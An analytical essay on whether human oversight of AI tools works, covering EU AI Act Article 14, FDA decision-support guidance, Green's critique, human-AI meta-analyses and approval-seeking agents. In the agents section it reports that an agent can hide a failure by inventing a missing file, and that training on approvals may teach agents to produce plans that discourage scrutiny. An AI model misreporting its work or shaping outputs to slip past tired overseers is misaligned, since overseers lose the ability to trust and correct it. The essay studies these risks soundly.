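Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as *high-risk*. Some are high-risk because they are used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, which would normally include software that analyzes mammograms. Machinery belonged to this second group until amendments in 2026 moved it to a list of products regulated mainly under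 their own safety laws.

Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text, under which an overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
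- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this as disproportionate. The article does not require the two people to look at the images before they see the software's answer. In the flight simulator, pairs of students who both saw the aid's messages made about as many errors as students working alone.

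Article 14 is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias, but it only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness did not help much in the simulator. Students who knew the aid could fail still followed most of its wrong instructions, and a lesson on automation bias only partly helped.

Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could apparently comply by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without testing whether anyone notices the system's mistakes. Technical standards may eventually add such a test, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

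Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to follow Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

### When a doctor's review replaces a regulator's

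In the EU, human oversight is one requirement among several. For some American medical software, it is a condition for avoiding the other requirements. A 2016 law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it before they sell it. The agency explains how it interprets this law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

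1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and does not replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

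The first criterion rules out the mole program, mammography software and polyp detectors, no matter how carefully doctors supervise them. A tool that checks a clinician's notes, like the one in Nairobi, might qualify.

The fourth criterion partly reflects the research. The FDA warns that automation bias can cause commission and omission errors, and gets worse when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

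However, this criterion concerns what the software makes possible, regardless of what doctors do with it. The guidance recommends that developers describe the data, the method and the results of any clinical studies in plain language. It says they may need to test usability "in some cases", but it doesn't generally require evidence that doctors read this material or catch mistakes by reading it. In the space-capsule experiment, some people opened all the evidence they needed and still accepted a wrong answer.

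The 2026 revision also relaxed the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects the changes to let more products reach the market without FDA review. A single recommendation may be harder to resist than a list. In the icing experiment, inaccurate advice worsened the pilots' performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

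### Green's objection

The European and American rules are both based on the assumption that a person with the information, authority and time to correct a tool will catch enough of its errors. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption in his 2022 law journal article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some of these policies ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

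Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do more harm than good. A ban on fully automated decisions, for example, allows an agency to use a faulty tool as long as someone approves each result. The promise of oversight legitimises a tool that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Allegheny County and the Wisconsin Supreme Court both relied on human discretion when they accepted risk scores.

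Oversight also shifts blame when a supervised tool causes harm, because the vendor can say the tool only gave advice and the agency can blame the official who accepted it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A screener with ten minutes for a report and no explanation of the score is in roughly that position.

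Green therefore proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the tool would need democratic approval.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the tool and has the best access to the data. But it applies only to new tools. An office whose staff make many mistakes unaided can carry on without justifying anything. If a new tool would reduce those mistakes, the office still can't use it until after a study and a public review, and the mistakes continue in the meantime.

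### What a person can add

Defenders of oversight reply that a person may have information the tool lacks. This is true in some cases, since the Allegheny screeners seem to have noticed many scores that were too low. The advantage depends on the job, though. A screener hears the caller's allegation, but a radiologist works from the same images as a mammography program.

A person can also hear an appeal. Someone who loses a benefit can explain that the records confuse her with her sister, and an official can check. This corrects errors even if the official who made the first decision accepted the tool's output without thinking. But people only appeal decisions they know about and dislike, so nobody appeals a mammogram that a radiologist wrongly judged clear. Appeals therefore work better for wrongful refusals than for missed dangers. The official who hears them also needs to judge the case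 without deferring to the same tool's output.

The last reply is that a person, unlike software, can be held accountable. Being able to question and discipline a named official has some value even if it prevents no errors, but accountability looks weaker as a way to prevent them. Making pilots more accountable had no significant effect on how well they checked the automation. It is also unfair to blame someone for a mistake that almost anyone would have made. Accountability would probably do more good if it also covered the managers who decide how long each review can take and whether to keep using the tool.

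### Two comparisons across 106 experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tests the assumption behind these laws. It pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the arrangement that Article 14 and the FDA address.

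The researchers compared the combination with the person alone, and also with whichever of the two did better alone. They expressed each difference as a number g, roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of scores.

If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). In a typical experiment, people benefited from the AI, but letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better still. The shortfall varied a great deal.

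| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row matters most for the law, because bail, credit and diagnosis are mostly choices between fixed options. The gain in the second row could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The last two rows show that people improved on the AI's results when they were the better judges and worsened them when they were not. The assumption behind the laws therefore becomes less safe as tools improve.

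Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When two scores are close and both are uncertain, the higher one is more likely to have been lucky, so comparing the combination with that score makes it look slightly worse than it is. This could hardly explain a gap of 0.54, but it makes small shortfalls less convincing.

Most of the experiments also used AI that is now obsolete, such as simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23, which might mean the combinations were improving.

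Newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they had made no significant difference in the older studies.

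These figures have weaknesses. Only 54 of the 451 experiments contributed to the comparison with the better of the two. Small experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The results combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the average of 0.53 doesn't measure how many mistakes were avoided. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The similarity to the 2024 result, which people compiled, is somewhat reassuring.

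### When overriding the tool adds errors

If a tool is more accurate than its overseer, the overseer's corrections can make the outcome worse. For example, suppose a tool decides 90% of 1,000 cases correctly, the overseer would decide 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 720 |
| Only the tool right | 180 |
| Only the overseer right | 80 |
| Both wrong | 20 |

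They disagree on 260 cases. If she can't tell when the tool is wrong, and overrides it in half the cases where it is wrong and half where it is right, she corrects 40 of its mistakes but spoils 90 of its right answers. The result is 150 errors, compared with 200 if she had worked alone and 100 if the tool had. A study that compared the supervised tool with the unaided person would show an improvement, although the oversight had added 50 errors to the tool's own.

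Overriding helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. If she overrode 60 of the tool's 80 correctable mistakes and only 30 of its right answers, the total would fall to 70 errors, fewer than either made alone. She could do this by overriding the tool only when she had information it lacked, such as something a patient's relative told her by phone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that, on decisions where the AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

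This doesn't mean the law should remove the right to override. Few deployers know how accurate their tool is on their own cases, and a tool that is better on average may be much worse for a particular group. The bail score would have led to many more needless bails if the court had used it alone. The right to override also protects people when a tool suddenly fails. But a deployer could require a written reason for each override, or send disagreements to a second person, and then check which overrides were right.

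Knowing that a recommendation came from software could also sway an expert. For example, an examiner might grade the same essay differently if she were told that the suggested grade came from AI rather than a colleague. That difference couldn't reflect the essay's quality. The label can be useful if she knows how accurate the AI usually is. Otherwise, it may change her response to both good and bad advice, and a general warning about automation bias may do the same.

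### AI agents that ask for approval

A tool that gives one recommendation per case is relatively easy to supervise. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, and ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent in this way weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

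The user has to pursue her own goal while also checking each step, remembering the plan and anticipating side effects. After many harmless requests, she starts approving them automatically, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". If an agent makes 300 requests a day, checking each for a minute would take five hours and cancel much of the benefit of having an agent. Checking each for five seconds would take only 25 minutes but would catch only obvious mistakes. The agent's summary may not help her either, because an agent can hide a failure, such as by making up a file it could not find.

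Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse. If a company treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident, simple plans that tired people approve. This could happen without anyone intending it, because what users approve is not always correct.

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They consider better explanations and logs necessary but not sufficient, since these help only if the reader is still paying attention. They also reject the view that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on future advances and because training on user preferences can reward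 outputs that discourage scrutiny.

The paper's case is strongest on attention, where it is consistent with decades of experiments on automation. It is weaker on lasting loss of ability, which the colonoscopy studies left in doubt. Much of the evidence about agents is self-reported by users. The paper also doesn't compare supervised agents with people doing the same work unaided, so it can't show that agents add errors overall.

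One of its remedies is a practical test of oversight, in which the deployer plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the overseer catches. If she catches 14 of 20, her catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With 140 of 200, it narrows to about 63% to 76%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and the deployer must remove any she misses before they do harm. Employees might also reasonably object if managers used the results to judge their performance. Still, the test would provide direct evidence about the assumption behind Article 14 and the FDA's guidance.

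### A rule based on the net effect

A supervised tool can be less safe than the process it replaced, even if its overseers catch a high share of its errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the AI system. Suppose a tool alone is wrong in 12% of cases, the supervised tool in 8% and the old process in 5%. The oversight is effective by that standard because it removes a third of the tool's errors, but the supervised tool still leads to three more errors per 100 decisions than the old process did.

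A law could regulate the net effect directly, by allowing a supervised tool only if the deployer shows that it does not increase harm. The deployer would have to:

- measure errors in the existing process, including any later checks that the tool would displace
- compare it with the supervised tool, preferably by assigning cases or offices at random
- decide in advance how to weigh different kinds of error and how large an increase would be unacceptable
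- report the results separately for groups that the tool might treat differently
- repeat the comparison after major updates, and keep some cases or sites without the tool

The tool would then have to pass a non-inferiority test like the one in the Swedish mammography trial. If the existing process is wrong in 10% of cases and the tool makes no difference, a deployer needs about 3,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than two percentage points. Ruling out an increase of more than one point takes about 14,000 in each group. A small clinic could not do this alone, so developers or regulators would have to run large trials, and each clinic could then check that its own patients and staff resemble those in the trial. Where selective labels hide errors, as in bail hearings, deployers would need a comparison like the one the Dane County researchers devised,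 and some harms would remain unmeasurable.

A more fundamental objection is that this rule would permit harm wherever existing practice is poor. For example, a tool could pass by lowering the share of valid claims that a benefits office wrongly rejects from 30% to 25%, although a quarter of people with valid claims would still lose money they are owed. An office whose rate rose from 5% to 7% with a tool could fail the test while treating people far more fairly. The rule could even reward an office for neglecting its work before applying to use a tool.

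A fixed limit on error rates can block tools that reduce errors. For example, if no office could use a tool when more than 10% of its decisions were wrong, claimants at the first office would face a 30% error rate instead of 25%. The same limit would have kept the language model out of Penda's clinics, where treatment errors remained common even though the tool reduced them.

A better approach would apply the fixed limit to the whole process, whether or not it uses AI. An office above the limit could adopt the tool as an immediate improvement but would still have to reduce its errors further, for example by hiring staff or simplifying its forms. The law could also require offices to compare the tool with other affordable improvements, so that they can't justify a mediocre tool by pointing only to their own bad record. People would still need rights to an explanation and an appeal, since a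 lower error rate doesn't help someone whose claim the office has wrongly rejected.
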